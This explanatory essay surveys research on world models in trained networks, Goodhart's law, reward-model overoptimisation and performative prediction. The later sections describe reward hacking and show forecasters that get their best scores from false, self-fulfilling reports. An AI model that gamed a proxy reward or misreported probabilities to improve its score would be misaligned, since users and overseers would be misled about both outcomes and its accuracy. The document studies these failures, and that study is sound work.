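Developers often adapt a model trained on prediction to other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue that a world model should make this easier. A physicist who knows Newton's laws can infer a lot from a few measurements, so a network that had learned those laws should need few examples to learn a task that depends on them.

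Their inductive-bias probe tests this by looking at how a model fills in the gaps in a small dataset. For Othello, where the state is the board, it works like this:

1. Assign each board an answer of 0 or 1 at random.
2. Fine-tune the model on 100 sequences of moves, each labelled with the answer for the board it leads to.
3. Record the model's answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different random datasets.

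The researchers check whether the model gives two sequences the same answer when both lead to the same board, and whether it tends to give different answers when the boards differ. They don't check whether the answers are right, because the answers are arbitrary. They score each property separately, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a model that always gave the same answer would treat identical boards alike but could not tell different boards apart.

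The table compares a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves with one that started from random parameters. The last three rows come from separate tasks, in which both networks learned to answer a simple question about the board after every move.

| | Random start | Trained on Othello moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Treats identical boards alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Distinguishes different boards | 0.84 | 0.62 |
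| Accuracy: does Black or White have more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half has more black discs? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: does Black have more discs on the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

By the probe's scores, learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to use the board position, although 99.9% of its top predictions were legal moves. But it clearly helped with real questions about the board, such as the number of black discs. The probe's answers are random except that they depend on the board, whereas the number of black discs can be worked out by combining information about parts of the board. A network with a partial or awkward representation of the board might therefore do well on questions like this and badly on the probe. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores transferred better, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and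 is based on only five types of network.

*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) gives separate evidence that a decodable state can help later learning. In its experiments, networks were first trained explicitly to model a cube puzzle, then all given the same small amount of training on solving it. The networks whose activations allowed the cube's state to be decoded more accurately also solved the puzzle more often. However, they had usually had more training overall, which could have helped in other ways.

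Vafa and colleagues then asked what the Othello models were tracking instead of the board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves. Since the training games were random, the best forecast for the next move is then the same for both, so the loss on that move does not reward distinguishing them. The transformer's score for distinguishing different boards was 0.63 when their legal moves differed and 0.46 when their legal moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

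Another experiment used a much simpler world, a walk along a line with up to five positions. Every type of network tested learned to predict legal steps perfectly. But on the longest line, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different ones apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory after each step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both networks made perfectly legal predictions, so the training loss did not distinguish between them, and the difference in scores came from their designs.

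### From orbits to forces

In the best-known part of the paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict planets' orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law explains why the orbits are ellipses, and it also applies to falling objects and tides.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict a planet's next position. The model was very accurate on new solar systems, where its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

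The inductive-bias probe involved fine-tuning this network on simple functions of the planets' state, meaning their masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine how the planets move. The fine-tuned network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself, which follows Newton's law:

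F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. After training on the forces at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, the network predicted the remaining forces badly. In a larger test with about 10,000 simulated systems, the researchers searched for a short formula that would reproduce the network's predictions. They got a different formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they instead predicted forces by looking up the most similar known states, using the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

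That comparison puts the network at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had to infer the masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Representing that mass would therefore have done little to improve the network's predictions, and the network could hardly have inferred it from positions anyway. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, so that only the distance changed within an orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. The formula was still wrong, with the force falling exponentially with distance.

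A smaller test covered three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without identifying the second set of numbers as forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other times were poor, although their training text would have included Newton's law many times. This is evidence about whether they identified that the law applied, not whether they had learned it. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

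### Was the problem the model or the test?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the network had learned about forces and that fine-tuning damaged this knowledge. They repeated the orbital experiment but left the network's parameters unchanged, training only a linear probe on its activations. They then compared methods on 50 test sets with conditions outside the original training distribution:

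| Method of predicting forces | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning only the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The first row shows that the probe couldn't have produced the result on its own. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning failed because its dataset was too narrow, since every star in it had the same mass. After fine-tuning, the network's activations carried less information about speed and distance but still carried information about mass.

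Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulation of exploding stars, the original network predicted badly, and the linear probe recovered almost no information about the energy of the gas. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, but the network had apparently learned the new task from scratch, so the improvement was little evidence of what it had learned before fine-tuning.

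This reply is convincing about decodability, but it doesn't refute Vafa and colleagues. They defined a world model by how a network learns new tasks, and a network that loses its knowledge of forces during fine-tuning fails that test. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted also only partly recovered Newton's law. It contained a 1/r² term, but that term was added to a leftover expression in distance and star mass instead of being multiplied by the masses.

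Nor does the probe show that the network uses forces to predict positions. For short time steps of length Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Rearranging this gives the acceleration, and therefore the direction of the force, as a weighted sum of three positions. A linear probe can therefore find the acceleration in any network whose activations contain its two latest inputs and an accurate prediction of the next position, even if the network never calculated it. To find out whether the network uses forces, researchers would need to edit the decoded force and check whether the predicted orbit changes to match, as Li and colleagues did with Othello boards.

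### Kepler's model or Newton's?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbital transformer had failed and tried to change its inductive bias. One cause was the way Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began with unrelated representations for the bins, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token representations explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, which is not enough to calculate distances precisely.

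Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, using a simpler set of simulated orbits around a fixed sun. At first, small errors built up and sent the predicted planets into the sun or off into space. Adding random noise to past positions during training made the transformers much more stable, and they predicted orbits better than transformers that used tokens.

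These networks still didn't settle on Newton's approach. What they learned depended on how many past positions they could see. The table gives the approximate share of variation that a linear probe explained:

| Past positions visible | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |

Newton's laws can predict the next position from the two latest ones, but a network restricted to those two can't fit an ellipse to a long history. A network given 100 positions apparently did fit an ellipse, and its forecasts were more accurate than the restricted network's. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two.

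The networks with the longer history had lower training loss, and they had learned the shape of the orbit more precisely than the force behind it. Every planet in the data moved in an ellipse around a single sun, so a network could predict well anywhere in the range covered by the data without having learned about gravity. Predictions based on the orbit's shape would differ from those based on the force if, for example, a passing star pulled a planet off course. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned Newton's law would cope better with such cases. The result is consistent with the theorems of Richens and Everitt, which derive causal knowledge from success under interventions, since the orbit data contains no interventions.

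A different kind of network produced a similar result. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated orbits. The model's internal frequencies almost exactly matched Kepler's law, which relates a planet's distance from its star to the length of its year. The law holds for orbits of any size, but it describes the orbits and not the force that causes them.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the tokens and added physics to the training instead. One version of the network was also trained to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its average squared error in predicting positions fell from 1.08 to 0.14, though the improvement varied a lot between training runs. Over five runs, this version beat the ordinary one every time, but it beat a version trained on an irrelevant quantity only three times,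 so some of the benefit may have come from having an extra task.

Another change had clearer effects on forces. The researchers described each planet's position relative to its star, and trained the network to predict how its own internal representation would change as the planet moved. They then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how well the predicted forces pointed in the right direction, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random directions would average:

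| Test orbits | Ordinary network | Changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| More elongated orbits | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Star with twice the mass | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The advantage therefore carried over to new conditions, although neither network was very accurate. These results come from a single pretraining run of each network, and the measure ignores the strength of the force. The more elongated orbits were within the range of the original training data, so they were new only to the fine-tuned force predictor.

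Christou and colleagues found that a version of the network that compared the positions and movements of the bodies had the lowest error on orbits like those in training. But the version with the extra training on its own representations did better on very elongated orbits and on forecasts several times as long. Someone choosing by ordinary test error would have picked the wrong network for those uses, as D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification would lead us to expect.

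### Facts that no single document states

Language models learn from much more varied data than lists of positions or moves, so they have more chances to combine evidence. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether they do in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a number. The distances together implied that the numbered city was Paris, but no document said so.

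The models could then name the city and answer other questions about it without seeing the documents again. In further tests, they inferred a coin's bias from records of single flips and described a function after seeing only examples of its inputs and outputs.

As with the map of 1,000 cities, a model could lower its loss by memorising each distance, but one that infers the location can also predict distances it hasn't seen. The networks inferred the location at least some of the time, helped by what they had already learned about Paris. Treutlein and colleagues describe this ability as unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

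The test questions differed from the fine-tuning documents, so these results are evidence that a model can use an inferred fact in a new setting. But if the documents had mistakenly given distances from Lyon, even a model that reasoned perfectly would have answered Lyon.

Later work suggests that the mechanism can be quite simple. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin found that in many published examples, fine-tuning in effect added a constant vector to the network's activations, which pushed the network towards a general concept. In the city example, the network would have learned to associate the number with its existing concept of Paris, which would explain why it applies the fact so easily to new questions. If so, such experiments would show more about how models connect new evidence to familiar concepts than about how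 they would discover an unfamiliar one.

### Calibration when conditions change

A model that is wrong in new conditions would do less harm if its probabilities reflected this. Log loss does reward calibration, but only on average over the training distribution. In the barometer example, the forecaster who always gives a 70% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated as long as the two groups of days are equally common. If the days with a 45% chance of rain become four times as common as those with a 95% chance, it rains on only 55% of days:

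0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55

The chance of rain for each barometer reading hasn't changed, so this is only covariate shift, and a forecaster who reads the barometer would still be calibrated. A predictor that gives the right probability in each situation stays calibrated when the mix of situations changes. But if it is calibrated only on average, errors that cancel out in training may no longer cancel out in the new mix.

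Calibration tends to get worse outside the training distribution. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested image and text classifiers on increasingly unfamiliar data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Calibration generally deteriorated as the data became less familiar, and good calibration on ordinary test data was a poor guide to calibration on unfamiliar data. The eye-scan models that D'Amour and colleagues trained are another example.

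Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large language models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability of knowing the answer. On new kinds of task, these estimates were less well calibrated but still helped distinguish questions that were harder for the model from those that were easier.

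Further training can worsen a model's calibration even when the questions stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the base model's confidence on a set of exam questions closely matched how often it was right, and that the match was much worse after the model was trained to be an assistant. That later training optimised more than the accuracy of text prediction, so the guarantee of a proper scoring rule no longer applied. GPT-4 is several generations old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

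Exam questions are also an easy case for a base model, because text about exam subjects is common on the web and the official answers mostly agree with it. If a textbook error appears in both the training text and the answer key, a model can be confident in the wrong answer and still score as well calibrated against the key.

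## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is that when people optimise a measurable proxy for what they want, the proxy tends to stop tracking it. Charles Goodhart stated the law in 1975, about monetary policy. For a trained predictor, the proxy is its score on the training data and the goal is accuracy about the world.

Goodhart's law describes training itself rather poorly, because with enough data, lowering a strictly proper loss can't make a predictor worse on its training distribution. The law fits much better when data is limited, or when people use a trained predictor to search for the option with the highest predicted value.

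### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four variants:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for lucky noise. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will find them less good, on average, than their height suggested.
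- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For instance, an instrument may give readings that are too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was built for.
- Causal: the person optimising intervenes in a way that breaks the link. A teacher who changes pupils' test scores raises the scores without adding to what they have learned.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

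Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this variant belongs under Goodhart's law, since including it would make the definition very broad. The objection matters here because ordinary noise makes a proxy overstate the goal but doesn't usually make the goal worse.

### Lowering the loss with unlimited data

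The entropy of the outcomes is the same for every predictor, so ranking predictors by expected log loss gives the same order as ranking them by excess loss. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point with a proxy that differs from the true reward by a constant. Its scores are wrong, but it ranks every output correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring of many outputs does no systematic harm. Whether a proxy does such harm depends on whether its errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

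A reward without this property can be highest for useless behaviour. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal reasoning, the reward depended on surface features of the answers and did not penalise non-committal ones, so non-committal answers were optimal. On 84 held-out examples, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell. Log loss, by contrast, penalises vague forecasts, such as 0.7 every day from a forecaster who doesn't read the barometer.

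The guarantee covers only the average score under the scoring rule used in training. A predictor can get worse in a rare situation while its average loss improves. It can also improve under one proper scoring rule and get worse under another, since log loss penalises near-certain wrong predictions more heavily than the Brier score does.

Nor does the guarantee extend from the record to the facts. Suppose that training on the log from the faulty rain gauge gradually lowers a forecast from 0.90 to 0.63:

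| Forecast | Excess loss on the gauge's log | Excess loss on the actual weather |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.259 | 0.154 |
| 0.70 | 0.011 | 0 |
| 0.63 | 0 | 0.011 |

Training makes the forecast more accurate about the weather until it reaches 0.70, then slightly less accurate. That resembles Goodhart's law, but the gauge misses one wet day in ten throughout, so optimisation hasn't caused the relationship between its readings and the weather to collapse. The loss of accuracy stops at 0.011 nats, however long training continues. It could be much larger if the record left out something that does happen. If the gauge never registered snow, training would push the forecast probability of snow towards zero, and the log loss on days when it snowed would grow without limit.

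The extremal variant of Goodhart's law arises only if someone moves the predictor into conditions its training data doesn't cover. Its forecasts there may well be wrong, but lowering the loss doesn't make those conditions more common.

The causal and adversarial variants hardly arise while a model learns from existing text, because its forecasts can't change that text. They can arise beforehand if a developer includes the test questions in the training data, which raises the test score without improving accuracy elsewhere, or if somebody publishes false pages in the hope that models will repeat them. They can also arise afterwards, when people act on a forecast and change the outcome.

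### Overfitting a finite sample

With a finite sample, the proxy can improve while the target gets worse. Suppose 1,000 programs each guess the results of ten coin flips. There is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right. A developer who picks that program has selected for luck, as in the regressional variant, and the program will be right about half the time on later flips. So far the selection has done no harm, since every other program would also be right half the time.

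Training the chosen program to be more confident does do harm:

| Probability given to each guess | Loss per flip on the ten flips | Expected loss per later flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.204 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 |

The program scores best on the sample when it is completely certain, but a single wrong forecast made with that certainty has an infinite loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, accordingly treat overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law in which loss on the training sample is the proxy and loss on new data from the same distribution is the target.

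Developers can detect overfitting by measuring the loss on examples kept out of training, and stop training when that loss begins to rise. Using a larger model can also reduce overfitting. A curve with ten adjustable parameters may have to swing wildly between ten data points to pass through them all, while one with 10,000 can pass through them smoothly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that as training loss falls, loss on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, which classical statistical theory did not predict.

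A language model that reads each document once has less opportunity to overfit. Each batch is new when the training program computes its loss, so the loss is a fair estimate of performance on the training distribution. Fine-tuning is more likely to overfit if it repeats a small dataset many times. But examples set aside from the faulty gauge's log have the same errors as the rest, so these methods don't bring the predictor closer to the facts.

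### What happens to reward models

Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The reward model is usually trained with log loss on the preferences, so more data should improve its predictions about answers like those it was trained on. But training pushes the language model toward answers with high ratings, which may be quite unlike the ones people compared.

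Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens. Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then had a language model generate n answers and chose the one that a smaller model rated highest. As n increased, the gold score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. It followed this formula:

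Gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of chosen answers and the language model's original distribution, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues found the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then showed that it held for n up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the second d.

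They argue that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with noise alone the gold score would keep rising with the predicted one. They attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even where extra length no longer helps.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and fits the reinforcement learning formula to them. So the problem doesn't depend on having a separate reward model.

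Data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose from up to 8,192 answers per prompt and recorded the highest average gold score before any decline. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. In their simplified theory, the most that selection can gain is:

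σ × √(2 ln(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among answers, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%. For the smallest reward model, a formula based on log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The labels also came from a model rather than people.

Retraining the reward model on new answers gives it data on the kinds of answers the search has reached. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows over-optimisation but that each further round helps less.

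### How much is the highest-rated option worth?

The same thing can happen whenever people choose an option because a predictor rates it highly. Suppose that each predicted value is the true value plus an independent error, and that both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then:

Average true value at a given prediction = prediction × (variance of true values) / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

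If the value and the error have equal variances, the selected option is on average worth half its prediction. The value and the error have the same distribution and add up to the prediction, so by symmetry each accounts for half of it on average.

The table compares this case with one in which predictions are exact except for one option in 1,000, which gets a huge random rating unrelated to its value. True values have a standard deviation of 1, and an option picked at random is worth 0 on average.

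| Options searched | Highest prediction, normal errors | True value of that option | True value with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With normal errors, the prediction is always too optimistic, but a longer search still finds better options. With rare huge errors, a short search does better because it will probably not include one, while a long search almost certainly will, making its choice no better than a random one.

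Halving every prediction corrects the optimism in the normal case. It also reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.5, so a predictor trained to minimise squared error on enough options of this kind would learn to do it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) therefore suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to beat, because you can "just use Bayes". Aouad and colleagues prove more generally, in their simplified model, that if each prediction is the expected value given the data, an option chosen using those data is worth, on average, what was predicted.

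The correction can change which option ranks highest, but only if the error variances differ. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A familiar option has a prediction of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, while an unfamiliar one has a prediction of 3 and an error variance of 4. Their expected values are 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar option is the better choice. A predictor that accurately estimated its own error in unfamiliar situations could avoid many bad choices, but calibration tends to get worse in those situations.

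El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They assume that errors are independent of true values and consider what happens as selection becomes stricter:

| True values | Errors | True value of the selected options |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
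| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average |

When an exponentially distributed error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is the same however high the threshold is. So once the required prediction is above 1, raising it further does not change the average true value. If the average error is 0.2, the average true value levels off at about 0.81.

If errors follow a power law, the average amount by which errors above a threshold exceed it grows with the threshold. An option of low value needs a larger error to qualify, so if it qualifies, its prediction tends to exceed the cutoff by more. The highest predictions can then belong to the worst qualifying options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that with such errors, selecting fewer than roughly the top 14% can be counterproductive even if predictions and true values have a correlation of 0.99.

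If true values also follow a power law, the result depends on whether they or the errors have the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds that the proxy remains excellent if the errors have the lighter tail. If the errors have a much heavier tail, further selection eventually becomes harmful, though in the paper's example this happens only after selecting about the top one in 4 million. In the worst case, the errors are not independent of the true values. If the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, the expected true value can fall without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance for every option.

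Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the effect of selection depends on more than the tails of the error distribution. In one of their examples, errors are large where true values are low, and strict selection drives the true value to its minimum, faster when the errors have a lighter tail. So a developer can't rule out this failure just by checking that very large errors are rare.

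These theorems don't establish what neural networks' errors look like. But training doesn't limit a network's errors outside the support, and a search over many unusual options is likely to find some with large errors in their favour. El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate this with a small simulation of a recommender system, tested with 100,000 settings of one parameter. The developer's estimate of user satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction, but it understated how addictive the recommendations were. The setting with the highest estimate, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while another setting had a true score of 56,539.

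Search can also go wrong inside the support if the predictor relies on a correlation that isn't causal. Suppose a city wants to end a drought and looks for the policy with the highest forecast of rain. If the predictor treats umbrellas as a cause of rain, the city might end up handing out umbrellas.

### Can we predict what a controlled model will write?

One writer on AI safety argues that some forms of control avoid these surprises. The argument concerns "mimics", models that generate text by sampling from their own predictions. Suppose a reader has learned from experience how often a book with 4.8 stars on Amazon is good. If a model has learned the distribution of real books well, its books have the same mix of features as real ones, so her estimate should apply to them too, even if she doesn't know how to write a book.

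The estimate can still hold after fine-tuning. Suppose the reward is zero for a book that has a chosen feature and minus infinity for one that lacks it, minus a penalty equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model. The best solution is then the original distribution restricted to books with the feature. If the feature is a 4.8-star rating, the proportion of 4.8-star books that are good stays the same.

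According to the argument, this works when the text alone determines the feature, but can fail when the feature depends on the world. Suppose the aim is to persuade a randomly chosen reader, and real books succeed 1% of the time. Only a book certain to persuade avoids the infinite penalty, so the model might write nothing but books arguing that the sky is blue. Knowing which real books have persuaded people would not have helped anyone predict this.

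The argument is sound for these rewards, but the book-rating example doesn't fit it well, because Amazon ratings come from readers. The rating is a feature of the text only if a program calculates it from the text. To see what could happen with real readers, suppose that:

- 10% of books are good, and each has an 8% chance of getting 4.8 stars.
- 0.01% of books are bad but use a trick that always gets 4.8 stars.
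- The rest are ordinary, and each has a 0.2% chance.

Now suppose we fine-tune a model with a reward of k for each 4.8-star rating, minus the same divergence penalty. The best solution multiplies each kind of book's original share by e^(k × its chance of getting the rating), then rescales the shares to sum to 1.

| Reward k | Generated books that get 4.8 stars | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
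| 0 | 1% | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 42% |
| 10 | 66% | 1% |

Even a moderate reward halves the reader's success rate, and a larger one makes a high rating almost useless as a sign of quality. The form of the reward causes this as much as the use of a feature of the world does. If a publisher generated books from the original model and kept only those that readers rated 4.8, 81% of them would still be good. Fine-tuning would give the same result if the reward were the logarithm of each book's chance of getting that rating.

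That reward would require a second predictor to estimate the chance for every book, and fine-tuning might then steer the model toward books whose chances the predictor overestimated. Readers might also change how they rate books once generated books became common.

The argument also assumes that the reader and the model have learned from enough data for their forecasts to agree, but it doesn't establish how much is enough. Its author gave the central claim only a 45% chance of being roughly true. Real fine-tuning also may not reach the ideal solution, even for a feature of the text itself, such as whether a program compiles. Korbak and colleagues used fine-tuning with a divergence penalty to try to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write only programs that compile, but some of the programs still failed to.

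## What happens when a prediction can change the outcome?

During pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, so its output can't change the text that determines its loss. Once people use the model, they may act on its predictions. A forecast of heavy traffic can lead drivers to take another road, and a forecast of a bank run can cause one. A prediction is self-affecting, or "performative" in the technical literature, if publishing it changes the chance of the predicted outcome.

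*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, treats this as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model. Text written before the model existed can describe how people reacted to earlier forecasts, but not how they react to the model's own. The chance of an outcome in a given situation now depends on the forecast, so this isn't covariate shift, and the W-fold bound on deployment loss doesn't apply even if every situation is as common as it was in training.

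### When a false report scores best

Suppose a website publishes a probability p that petrol stations will run dry this weekend. Drivers who see a high figure fill their tanks early, which raises the actual chance. Suppose that chance is 0.1 + 0.8p. A prediction is self-consistent if it equals the chance that results from publishing it. The only self-consistent prediction here is 0.5, because p = 0.1 + 0.8p only when p = 0.5.

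Let q be the actual chance. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score into two parts:

Expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first part is the error in the report. The second is the variance of the outcome, which is small when the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. A normal forecast affects only the first part, but the petrol forecast affects both:

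| Report | Actual chance | Error part | Variance part | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.002 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The expected score is 0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)², so the self-consistent report, 0.5, gets the worst expected score. A report of 1 is false, because the chance of a shortage is then only 0.9, but it makes the outcome much easier to predict. A report of 0 does equally well, so the website's expected score is the same whether it causes a shortage or prevents one.

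Log loss makes complete certainty too risky, but it has a similar effect. The reports that score best are about 0.96 and 0.04, but the actual chances are then 0.87 and 0.13.

The problem also arises when people react less strongly. If the actual chance is 0.6 + 0.25p when the report is p, the self-consistent report is 0.8, with an expected Brier score of 0.160. A report of 0.95 gets the lowest possible expected score, 0.149, even though the actual chance is then only 0.84.

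Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with exactly one self-consistent report in which a different report scores better. They also consider cases where the way outcome probabilities react to the report is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. In these cases, the best report among those that give every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

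They also limit how false the best report can be. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, we can derive the limit in a few lines. Suppose the actual chance q rises by α for each unit increase in p. Then:

Expected Brier score = p² − 2pq + q

Slope of the score as p changes = 2(p − q) + α(1 − 2p)

Setting the slope to zero gives p − q = α(p − 0.5)

The gap between the report and the actual chance is therefore at most α/2. When α is 0.25, the report can be off by up to 12.5 percentage points, and in the example above it was off by about 11. When α is above 0.5, the loss has a maximum instead of a minimum where its slope is zero, which is why the best petrol reports were at the extremes.

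The errors were similar in size with more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each. On average, the best report under the Brier score was 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the self-consistent report, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities.

These errors depend on how strongly people react. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests for such reactions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The community's forecasts tended to move toward those of language models, with a correlation of 0.20, but the effect disappeared after the analysis accounted for both moving toward the truth. However, Metaculus users are unlikely to defer to a model, because their average Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model tested (lower is better). People with less forecasting experience may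 rely on models more.

### Changing the score or the question

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a scoring rule can make the gap as small as we like, if we know a limit on how strongly people react. But any such rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. In their example, a human expert earns millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might predict poorly at probabilities where the rule gave little reward for accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

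Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the error part. This requires an estimate of the variance, which a one-off event can't provide, so the same forecast must apply to at least two independent outcomes. If the website published one petrol forecast for several similar towns, it could compare the forecast with the share of towns that ran dry and subtract an estimate of the part due to chance. The expected score would then be 0 for a report of 0.5 and 0.01 for a report of 1.

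Some situations have no self-consistent report. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A report above 70% makes the chance 20%, and any other report makes it 90%. The report with the lowest expected loss is exactly 70%, which withholds the care and leaves the patient with a 90% chance of dying.

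The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each course of action. If the forecasts affect the patient only through the choice of care, the correct answers are always 90% and 20%, whatever the predictor reports. But the predictor can still do better by lying:

| Forecast without extra care | Forecast with extra care | What the doctors do | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | Give it | 0.16 |
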